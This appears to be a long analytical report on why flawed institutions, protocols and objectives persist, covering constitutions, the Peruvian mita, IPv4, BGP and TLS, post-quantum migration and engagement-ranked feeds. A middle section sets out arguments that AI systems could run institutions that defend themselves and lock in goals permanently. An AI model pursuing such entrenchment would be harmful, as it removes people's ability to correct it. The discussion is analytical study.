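| Years since adoption | Share surviving, constant risk | Share surviving, steeply falling risk |
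|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 16% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1.9% |

About 19 percent of real constitutions survive to age 50, which is closer to the constant-risk column. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) reports that the risk peaks at around age 15 and is about a quarter lower by age 50. Few constitutions have lasted much longer, so nobody can estimate the later risk with confidence. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

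The average risk that an institution will end can fall with age even if no single institution becomes safer. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 7 percent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. After 50 years, nearly all the survivors are from the lower-risk half, so the average risk has dropped from 4 percent to about 1.3 percent.

A flawed clause can also outlive its constitution if drafters copy it into the next one. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so drafters seldom start from nothing. If they copied a clause nine times out of ten, and nobody amended it in the meantime, its typical life would be 190 years instead of 19. For the clause to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, they would have to copy it about 98 times out of 100. Drafters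 are unlikely to copy a harmful clause that consistently, though they are more likely to if nobody has noticed the harm.

### Harm that continues after repeal

Abolishing an institution may not end its effects. The best-known evidence comes from the *mita*, a forced labor system in colonial Peru and Bolivia. From 1573 to 1812, Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the system's boundary. Much of that boundary follows steep mountain slopes, where the two sides differ for other reasons. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where elevation and ethnic makeup were statistically the same on both sides, and where tax records from just before 1573 showed no difference.

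Dell estimated from a 2001 survey that the mita still lowered household consumption in the affected districts by around 25 percent. She also estimated that it raised the share of schoolchildren with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points. She attributes these effects to differences in land ownership and roads. Colonial officials discouraged large estates in the mita districts because the estates would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, large landowners became powerful and later lobbied the government for roads. Peru broke up the estates in the 1970s, but small farmers there still use the roads to reach markets.

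If Dell is right, a harmful rule can shape what people build, and its effects can last for generations after repeal. The hospital formula could do this on a smaller scale. If hospitals trained fewer surgeons for twenty years because the bonus rewarded first appointments, the shortage of surgeons would continue after repeal.

Many studies of this kind may have overstated their certainty. Neighboring places tend to resemble each other, so 200 towns may provide much less evidence than 200 independent cases. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated pairs of unrelated random maps and tested whether one predicted the other. When places up to about a third of the map's width apart tended to be alike, nearly half the tests found a "significant" relationship, whereas a sound test should find one 5 percent of the time. Kelly then examined 27 published studies and judged only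 about a quarter of the results robust.

Kelly tested each study's simplest calculation, before adjustment for other differences between places. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a new paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested the fully adjusted calculations, and the results were worse. Of 30 studies, 2 had effects that were significant at the usual 5 percent level and 2 more at the looser 10 percent level. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove any individual study. The effects may be large or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

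Dell's study is less vulnerable to this criticism because it compares nearby districts and supports its explanation with land records from 1689 and 1940. But Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) found that, across 25 studies, careful designs generally did no better than naive ones. A reader can reasonably believe that some institutions do harm for centuries after they are abolished, while doubting the exact size of Dell's estimates.

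### What brings institutions down

Political shocks end many institutions. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a coup more than doubled the risk of a constitution ending and that defeat in war raised it by about half, although over half of constitutions survived even major shocks. War also made US agencies roughly two and a half times as likely to end, which Lewis attributes to presidents reorganizing the government to fight. Economic hardship can also push Congress to cut agencies, but Lewis found only weak evidence that higher unemployment did so.

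Changes of government mattered more consistently. An agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled the presidency and Congress when it created the agency and the other party later won both. In 1994 Republicans campaigned on cutting government and named three science agencies in the Interior Department as targets. After winning Congress, they abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its work. They also abolished a second agency, but moved most of its staff and functions into the third.

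New technology and outside pressure can also undo long-standing policies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They also note that printing helped Protestantism spread. The effect of generational turnover is less clear. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people did not age.

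None of these forces targets subtle mistakes. A new government attacks what its opponents built, but a hospital formula that passed unanimously on technical advice isn't associated with any party. Even a change of regime may not end an institution. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy with significant amendments. Politicians also have reason to hesitate before ending an agency they dislike, because termination is irreversible and a replacement costs money (Carpenter and Lewis, *Political Learning from Rare Events*). An organized movement can campaign against a single rule, but hidden harms rarely provoke such a movement.

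The formula's obscurity also helps reformers. If no party is proud of it, a minister can drop it without appearing to give in to the opposition.

### Gradual change

Institutions can also change by slower routes than coups and elections. Thelen and the political scientist James Mahoney described four in 2010, including layering, mentioned in the previous section. These routes would affect an embedded objective in different ways.

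| Route | What people do | Example with the hospital formula | Effect on the wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Replace the old rule with a new one | A new formula pays for patients' recovery | Removes it, unless the new rule copies the old definitions |
| Layering | Add another rule on top | A recovery bonus joins the waiting-time bonus | Weakens it, and may outweigh it |
| Drift | Leave the rule alone while circumstances change | Online consultations make first appointments immediate everywhere | Leaves it in the text, where it may do less harm or more |
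| Conversion | Use the same rule for a new purpose | Officials reinterpret "first appointment" to mean first treatment | Removes it, though the wording stays |

Displacement can easily leave the same objective under a new name, even though it looks like the most thorough kind of change. If the ministry orders a new formula while every hospital's software still records only first appointments, the people drafting it will be tempted to use the data they have. An AI system that drafts the replacement from the old text may also carry over the old definition without anyone asking for it.

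Whether layering works depends on the size of the incentives. Suppose a hospital earns a £50 bonus for each new patient a surgeon sees, and in an hour the surgeon can either see four new patients or do half of an operation. If the ministry adds a £300 bonus for each successful operation, an hour of operating earns £150, while an hour of first appointments still earns £200. The hospital will keep favoring appointments until the new bonus exceeds £400. With a smaller bonus, the ministry could announce a reform while the embedded objective stayed the same.

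Conversion needs the least political effort, since a ministry might do it with a guidance note. But officials would first have to realize that the definition was the problem, and lawyers might object that the wording doesn't allow the new meaning. Drift can happen without anyone noticing a problem, so nobody can rely on it to correct a flaw.

A constitution can change a great deal through gradual amendment, so its age alone does not show whether its original political choices still hold. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, report that Norway has made 316 amendments to its 1814 constitution, in 67 different years. Under what is formally the same constitution, the country went from a constitutional monarchy in which mostly property owners and civil servants could vote to a parliamentary system with universal suffrage.

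### Institutions run by AI

The historical rates may not hold if AI takes over running institutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs an annual risk of ending of about seven in ten million, so their argument holds only if AGI can remove nearly every cause of change described above.

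When an institution sets out its goal in written rules, the rules leave gaps that later readers fill in differently. The institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed the goal at length with the founders and could judge new cases as they would have. Keeping several copies would protect the system from damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error, the majority is wrong 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001 percent.

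The institution must then keep pursuing the goal. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die. AI systems could do all the work instead, if people had learned how to give them the intended goals. Those systems might still change as they learned about the world, so the institution could regularly use a fresh copy of the original to check their decisions.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. The institution could then keep backups around the world and watch for anyone building a rival. They consider the storage and defense steps solid but are less certain about keeping AI systems faithful to their goals. They claim that all this is feasible, but say little about how likely it is.

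MacAskill adds in his essay on persistent path-dependence that a group would not need the full technology at the start. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, then use those 20 to prepare for 40 more. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, the point at which a group extends its hold on power faster than the hold runs out.

The argument depends on how much safer each period is than the last. If the government has a 95 percent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 70 percent chance of surviving seven, which add up to 1,270 years. But that chance keeps shrinking as more periods pass, and the government eventually falls. If it instead halves the risk of failure each period, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, it has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Permanent lock-in therefore requires rulers who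 keep reducing the risk of failure, and MacAskill expects AI to help them do so.

### When nobody wants to keep the flaw

Both arguments mainly concern people who want to preserve something. As evidence that rulers would use such powers, MacAskill cites purges and persecutions, from the crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror. Nobody has a comparable motive to defend a mistaken definition of waiting time. The insurers and software firms that profit from it might lobby for it, but they would be very unlikely to monitor the population to protect it.

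Some parts of the argument also apply to accidental flaws. Perfect copying would preserve them, but it adds little because the text of a statute already doesn't decay. A world government would remove the neighboring countries whose different rules might expose the flaw. If officials lived and served indefinitely, fewer newcomers would arrive to ask why the clock stops at the first appointment, but the officials would also have much longer to see the results of their decisions.

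The idea of escape velocity applies less well to accidental flaws. A government that wants to stay in power can look for the next threat and prepare for it. An accidental flaw has only its accumulated dependents to protect it, through the increasing returns described in the previous section. They may make it harder to remove each year, but they don't plan, and a new technology could take away their reasons for keeping it.

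Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values could stabilize by default, with little deliberate effort, if people stopped aging, technology stopped advancing, AI systems reliably pursued any goal their owners chose, and no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage. However, this would stabilize what powerful people care about, and an accidental flaw is by definition something they do not care to keep. If they still wanted sick people to get timely care, they would have a permanent reason to fix the formula once they understood it.

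The most plausible route to a permanent accident combines the two cases. People might deliberately build an AI-run institution to preserve a whole legal order they valued, without knowing that the order contained a flaw. The safeguards would protect the flaw too. A fresh copy of the original AI system would confirm that hospitals should stop the clock at the first appointment, because that was what the original had learned. Majority votes among copies wouldn't help, since every copy would have learned the same thing.

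Even then, how long the flaw lasted would depend largely on what the founders allowed people to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Voters could then still correct the formula, so the flaw would last only until they did. Founders who allowed no such changes could make the flaw permanent, but that would fall outside this scenario, in which people keep the formal authority to repair it.

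## Internet protocols and standards that outlive their known defects

People have kept using some flawed internet protocols and standards for thirty years, even though engineers have publicly described the defects and built replacements. No ruler protects the internet's oldest flaws, and hardly anyone defends them. This makes them useful evidence on the fourth premise, that people with the power to remove a flaw leave it in place. People have almost entirely repaired some other technical defects, so researchers can compare the cases to look for what made the difference.

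Most of these cases concern *protocols*, the shared rules that let machines exchange messages.

| Defect | Recognized | Repair available | Spread of the repair by 2026 | What moved or blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 has too few addresses | About 1990 | 1995 (IPv6) | About 30% of web requests | Early adopters save little; address sharing eases the shortage |
| BGP lets networks announce routes to addresses they don't own | By 1997 | 2011 (partial) | Over half of IPv4 routes | Those who check routes mostly protect others |
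| Email senders can forge their address | 1980s | 2006–2012 | Gmail and Yahoo require it of bulk senders | Two large receivers set a date |
| Attackers can forge answers from DNS, the internet's address book | 1990 | 2005 | Roughly one in twenty .com names | Work for site owners, little visible gain |
| SHA-1, a method of fingerprinting files, is weak | 2005 | 2001 (SHA-2) | Nearly all web certificates | Browser makers set a date |
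| TLS 1.0 and 1.1, early web encryption, are weak | 2011 | 2008 (TLS 1.2) | Nearly all web traffic | Browser makers set a date |
| Programs store years as two digits | By 1971 | Always | Nearly complete by 2000 | The calendar set a date |

### IPv4 and a benefit that comes last

Every device on the internet needs an address to receive data. IPv4, the addressing standard adopted in 1983, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. Its successor, IPv6, allows 2¹²⁸, far more than the internet needs. The central reserve of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011.

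A device that has only an IPv6 address can't directly reach a website that has only an IPv4 address. Suppose 40 percent of an online shop's customers can use IPv6. Adding IPv6 gains the shop no customers, because those people can already reach it over IPv4, and the shop must then maintain two systems. Switching IPv4 off would save money but cut off the other 60 percent. Even if 95 percent of customers had IPv6, the shop would lose one in twenty. Arthur's model of increasing returns explains only part of this. The shop gets the main saving from IPv6 when almost everybody else has finished switching to it.

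*Network address translation*, which engineers introduced in 1994, lets many devices share one IPv4 address. A household needs only one address, and a mobile operator can serve many customers with each one. This workaround has kept IPv4 usable and so helped it survive.

Scarcity has also given addresses a price. Since 2024 Amazon's cloud service has charged half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. A shop with ten servers would pay about $440 a year, which is probably less than the cost of a week of the engineering work needed to avoid the charge. The price matters more to a company that needs millions of addresses. The Indian mobile operator Jio, which launched in 2016, built its network around IPv6 from the start and had few old systems to convert. According to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*, when both versions were available in 2025, IPv6 carried over two-thirds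 of requests in India, compared with less than a third worldwide.

IPv6's global share may have stopped growing. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and puts IPv6 at 29.5 percent of requests, down from 31.3 percent a year earlier. Bots rose from 30 to 35 percent of requests over the same year. Many bots run in data centers that still use IPv4, so the decline may not reflect a change among human users.

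### Routes, names and the people who pay

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and the original design has no way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. A larger provider passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours.

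In the partial repair, called RPKI, the owner of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks then reject announcements that contradict the statement. Signing takes little work, but it protects the owner only if other networks check. A network that checks mostly protects other people's addresses. But if an owner makes a mistake in its statement, the checking network's customers lose access to a site that still works elsewhere, and they complain to their own provider.

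Even so, PPC Land reports that 53.9 percent of IPv4 routes had valid signed statements in 2025. Adoption got easier once the largest carriers began rejecting false routes, because their checks also protect smaller networks that have done nothing.

RPKI confirms only where a route ends, so an attacker can still lie about the path to it. BGPsec, a stronger repair published in 2017, requires every network along the path to sign, and almost no one uses it. If half of all networks adopted it at random, a path through four networks would be fully protected only 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). With 80 percent adoption, the figure would be 41 percent.

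The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, has a similar problem. An attacker who forges an answer can send a visitor to a fake site. Site owners can sign their answers, but the signature helps only if the visitor's provider checks it, and an expired signature can make the site unreachable. Most owners don't sign, partly because web encryption already catches many of the fake sites.

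Email began with the same split, since senders had to do the work of authentication while recipients benefited from fewer forgeries. Google and Yahoo changed this in February 2024 by requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages or risk having them blocked. Google later reported a 65 percent fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. The two companies had no formal authority over email, but they served enough recipients to make authentication worth the effort for senders.

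### Equipment that rejects anything new

A protocol can also become hard to change because of machines that neither the sender nor the receiver controls. These *middleboxes* include firewalls, school filters and devices that inspect a company's traffic. Many manufacturers programmed them for the messages that existed at the time. If such a device drops whatever it doesn't recognize, even two up-to-date computers can't communicate through it using a new version of the protocol. Engineers call this *ossification*.

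TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web connections, ran into this before its release in 2018. The trouble developed in a few steps:

1. A browser opened a connection with a message offering TLS 1.3.
2. The rules said that older equipment should ignore unfamiliar options, but some middleboxes dropped the connection.
3. The user saw an error, tried a browser that hadn't been updated, and found that it worked.
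4. The user blamed the new browser, so its maker had reason to withdraw the feature.

Only a small share of connections failed, but in a browser with a billion users, a failure affecting 1 percent of them would anger ten million people. In 2017 Google had to pause its rollout after one manufacturer's filter caused thousands of school Chromebooks in Maryland to lose their connections.

The designers eventually disguised the new version as the old one. A TLS 1.3 connection lists TLS 1.2 in the original version field and its true version in a separate extension. It also includes a message that does nothing except make the exchange look familiar to middleboxes. Chrome now regularly sends meaningless values in such extensions, a practice called GREASE, to expose equipment that rejects unfamiliar ones. The disguise worked. According to TechnologyChecker, 93.9 percent of web traffic in the third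 quarter of 2026 used TLS 1.3 or QUIC, a newer protocol with TLS 1.3 built in. But the original version field will probably hold a false value for as long as anyone uses TLS.

### How people removed SHA-1, old TLS and two-digit years

SHA-1 turns any file into a short fingerprint. Certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, once relied on these fingerprints. An attacker who could make two certificates with the same fingerprint could ask an authority to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the fake. In 2005 researchers showed that making such a pair would take much less computation than the designers had intended. A replacement already existed, but most websites kept SHA-1 for another decade because it worked in every browser.

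Browser makers and certificate authorities then agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, but some payment companies needed exceptions that year because shops' card terminals couldn't accept the newer certificates. Chrome and Firefox began rejecting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. A month later, researchers published the first two files with matching SHA-1 fingerprints.

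The makers of the four main browsers followed a similar plan for TLS 1.0 and 1.1. In October 2018, they jointly announced that they would drop both in 2020. Only about 1 percent of connections still used them by then, so the browser makers were mostly finishing a change that was already well advanced.

These replacements succeeded partly because a few companies could update most of the world's browsers automatically and penalize websites that didn't switch. After January 2017, browsers showed a security warning to visitors of websites that still used SHA-1. By contrast, a website that stays on IPv4 still works for nearly everyone.

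The Year 2000 repair had no such central group, but everyone faced the same deadline, and an organization that fixed its payroll program benefited whether or not others fixed theirs. Programmers had saved memory by storing 1975 as "75", so many programs would have read "00" as 1900. People had known about the problem since at least 1971, and the repair cost several hundred billion dollars worldwide by common estimates. Many programmers only postponed the problem with a cheap repair, such as telling software to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

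### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A larger replacement is now under way. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the main methods for agreeing on secret keys and signing messages. No such machine exists yet. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first *post-quantum* standards, which should resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

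Post-quantum encryption has spread quickly. It was used for 29 percent of human web traffic to Cloudflare at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025), 52 percent by that November (PPC Land), over 65 percent in April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) and 73 percent by December (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Growth has slowed from more than two percentage points a month to about one, which is to be expected once most people have an updated browser.

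Here an early adopter doesn't have to wait for everyone else. An updated browser and an updated website can use the new method immediately, and each falls back on the old one if the other hasn't been updated. The benefit is also immediate, because attackers who record the traffic today won't be able to decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. Cloudflare switched the new method on for its customers in 2022 and browser makers later did the same for their users, so most people never had to decide anything.

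Change has been slower where special hardware is involved. Cloudflare attributes years of delay in changing IPsec, a protocol companies use to link their offices, to the need for equipment from many manufacturers to work together.

Authentication, the proof that a website or software update comes from its real owner, is further behind. The connections in the 73 percent figure still use the older kind of certificate. Adding a new kind isn't enough, because an attacker who can break the old kind can present a forged old certificate for as long as browsers accept it. But websites have to keep the old kind for visitors whose browsers can't read the new one. After the old method is gone, organizations also have to replace passwords and access tokens that it may have exposed. Cloudflare estimated in April that the whole process would take "years, not months", though it also described ways for websites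 to block these attacks before every old browser disappears.

#### Deadlines and the events of December 2026

Governments have set deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography and have since moved them earlier. The US target set in 2022 was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, requires federal agencies to convert their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures. National security systems have a separate schedule, under which new purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027.

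An agency ordered to replace its old cryptography must first find it. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. Agencies lacked experts, ways of listing the cryptography they used, and plans for testing replacements. The report is the public version of one from September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since.

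AI then made the change more urgent. On December 2, 2026, three US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The offices said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On December 3, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full conversion from 2029 to 2027.

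Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected methods, but they said the NIST post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies moved their own conversion from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

So far the acceleration is mostly promises. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027. In April, Cloudflare had planned to support them for visitors by the middle of that year, so its nearest milestone is only a few months earlier, although its final deadline is two years earlier. Large technology companies have the staff to move fast, but hospitals and water utilities may not. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national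 security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

The new standards carry some risk too. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of them. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the government's advisory to this research, but the joint statement describes the newly found weaknesses as unrelated to it. Otto also reports that the advisory treated the ability to replace an algorithm as equal in importance to the algorithm's strength. Organizations that convert in a hurry and build in the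 new methods as rigidly as the old ones could face the same work again.

### A lower bound, with conditions

In most of these cases, experts agreed on what was wrong. A wrong objective in a law may go unnoticed, and once someone points it out, others may dispute that it is wrong. How long a flaw lasts therefore depends on how long it takes for somebody to notice it, for enough people to agree, and for them to switch. IPv4 is mainly an example of how long the last step can take. Engineers recognized the address shortage by about 1990 and published a replacement five years later, but the switch is still far from complete after another 31 years.

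These cases give a lower bound on how long an equally entangled flawed objective would last. If thousands of independent organizations had to change an AI-drafted protocol together, they would need at least as long as they take to fix an acknowledged defect, plus the time it took to notice the flaw and settle any disagreement about it.

The bound doesn't hold for most laws and funding formulas, such as Kingsland's ordinance or the hospital formula, because one body can change them for everyone. The shortage of IPv4 addresses also comes from the format, so nobody could end it by rewriting a definition. The best-known protocol defects are a biased sample. Engineers still discuss IPv4 and BGP because the repairs took so long, and few people remember defects that took a week to fix.

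People could tolerate IPv4 because address sharing let nearly everyone stay online. They would have a much stronger reason to replace a rule that caused obvious and severe harm.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found show how much fixing a defect can depend on someone noticing it. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, and organizations relied on the affected methods without knowing about them. After the two companies reported the problem, several organizations shortened their schedules by years, which they could do because NIST had already finished a replacement to counter a different threat, quantum computers. By contrast, a ministry that discovers a flaw in its funding formula may first have to design a replacement.

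## Recommender systems that optimize engagement

The owner of a social media feed can change what the feed rewards within days, whereas replacing IPv4 requires thousands of organizations to act. Critics have argued for more than a decade that feeds reward the wrong thing, and some of the companies' own researchers have agreed. The companies have revised their formulas many times, yet the largest feeds still mostly reward *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, replying and watching. Engagement is a proxy for what users want, and it also earns money because platforms sell advertising.

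### How a feed ranks posts

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. When someone opens an app, the system collects candidate posts, often a thousand or more. For each post, a machine-learning model uses the person's past behavior to predict how likely they are to click or reply and how long they will watch. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. People usually choose the weights.

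Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and each minute of viewing has a weight of 0.5. The table compares two posts under two possible weights for a reply.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes of viewing | Score if a reply weighs 3 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photos | 30% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| A political insult | 5% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

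The wedding photos rank first when a reply has a weight of 3, but the insult ranks first once the weight exceeds 5. An engineer might raise the weight to encourage conversation, without having any view about insults.

Real formulas have more terms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the weights Twitter published that spring, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

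### How the proxy changed

Until 2012 YouTube mainly recommended videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles, since a click counted even if the viewer left after five seconds. That year YouTube began to favor videos that would keep people watching. Views immediately fell by about 20 percent, but the company kept the change. Watch time was a better proxy for viewer satisfaction than clicks, but people can watch for three hours and regret it. YouTube later began asking samples of viewers to rate videos and trained a model to predict those ratings. It uses the predictions alongside watch time.

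Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 show that the formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", and up to 30 for a substantial comment. The stated purpose was to bring friends and family closer together, but the formula rewarded posts that provoked a response, as arguments often do. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had begun posting more attacks on their opponents because those posts now spread further.

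Around 2017, Facebook began giving all emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. In 2019, its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. The company reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

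Both companies were able to change a bad proxy, and they replaced particular measures every few years, but most of the replacements still counted something people do on the platform.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

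The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it chose would be angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. The chosen tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (by 0.17).

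Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But when asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, and they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower.

A defender of engagement could reply that behavior is a better guide than surveys, because people may tell researchers what they think they ought to want. Stated preferences also have problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility,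 they removed much of it without narrowing the range of views. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results.

### Effects on political attitudes

Experiments disagree on whether feeds change what people believe, which would be a more serious problem than showing them things they dislike.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Related experiments that reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts also found little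 change in attitudes. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against unreliable news during the study period, so the algorithmic feeds in the experiment were not quite the usual ones.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that these experiments were incomplete, because they only switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on.

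Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. The likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm exposed people to conservative activists, whom they began to follow. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before.

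If this explanation is right, much of a flawed formula's effect could persist after a company removes it, as Dell argues the mita's effects did after Spain abolished it. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure. The experiment also tested X's algorithm as a whole, including any preferences of its owner, so it can't show that optimizing for engagement caused the shift. Neither switch affected partisanship or *affective polarization* (hostility toward the other party).

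A more targeted change did shift affective polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users, recruited in the summer of 2024, installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts up or down the feed for a week.

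People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the effects may have faded later.

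Together, these studies indicate that ranking by engagement shows people more anger than they would choose to see, and that changes to a feed can move some attitudes slightly. They don't establish that engagement ranking caused the rise in polarization. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues also found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which complicates the popular account of algorithms leading people to extremism.

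### Giving users another feed

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use *profiling*. Profiling means analyzing personal data to predict a person's interests or behavior.

The rule changes how a feed uses personal data but leaves the company free to choose the feed's objective. A feed that shows everyone in Belgium the most-watched videos in Belgium involves no profiling, yet it still favors videos that keep people watching. The alternative feed also doesn't have to be the default. On X, where users could choose a chronological feed with one tap, 76 percent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the algorithmic feed. Companies can also make the choice tiresome. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom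 sued Meta, a Dutch court ordered the company in October 2025 to stop returning people to the profiled feed once they had chosen the other one.

*Bridging-based ranking* changes the objective to favor posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 100 people from each of two political camps see two posts. The first gets 90 likes from one camp and 10 from the other, and the second gets 45 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the first post on top, 100 to 90. If each post is instead scored by its likes from the camp that liked it less, the second wins 45 to 10.

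X uses bridging in Community Notes, its system for adding context to misleading posts. It publishes a note only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. Bridging is still a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A true statement that one camp dislikes will score badly, and writers can learn to aim for bland statements that both camps accept.

### Courts and regulators in 2026

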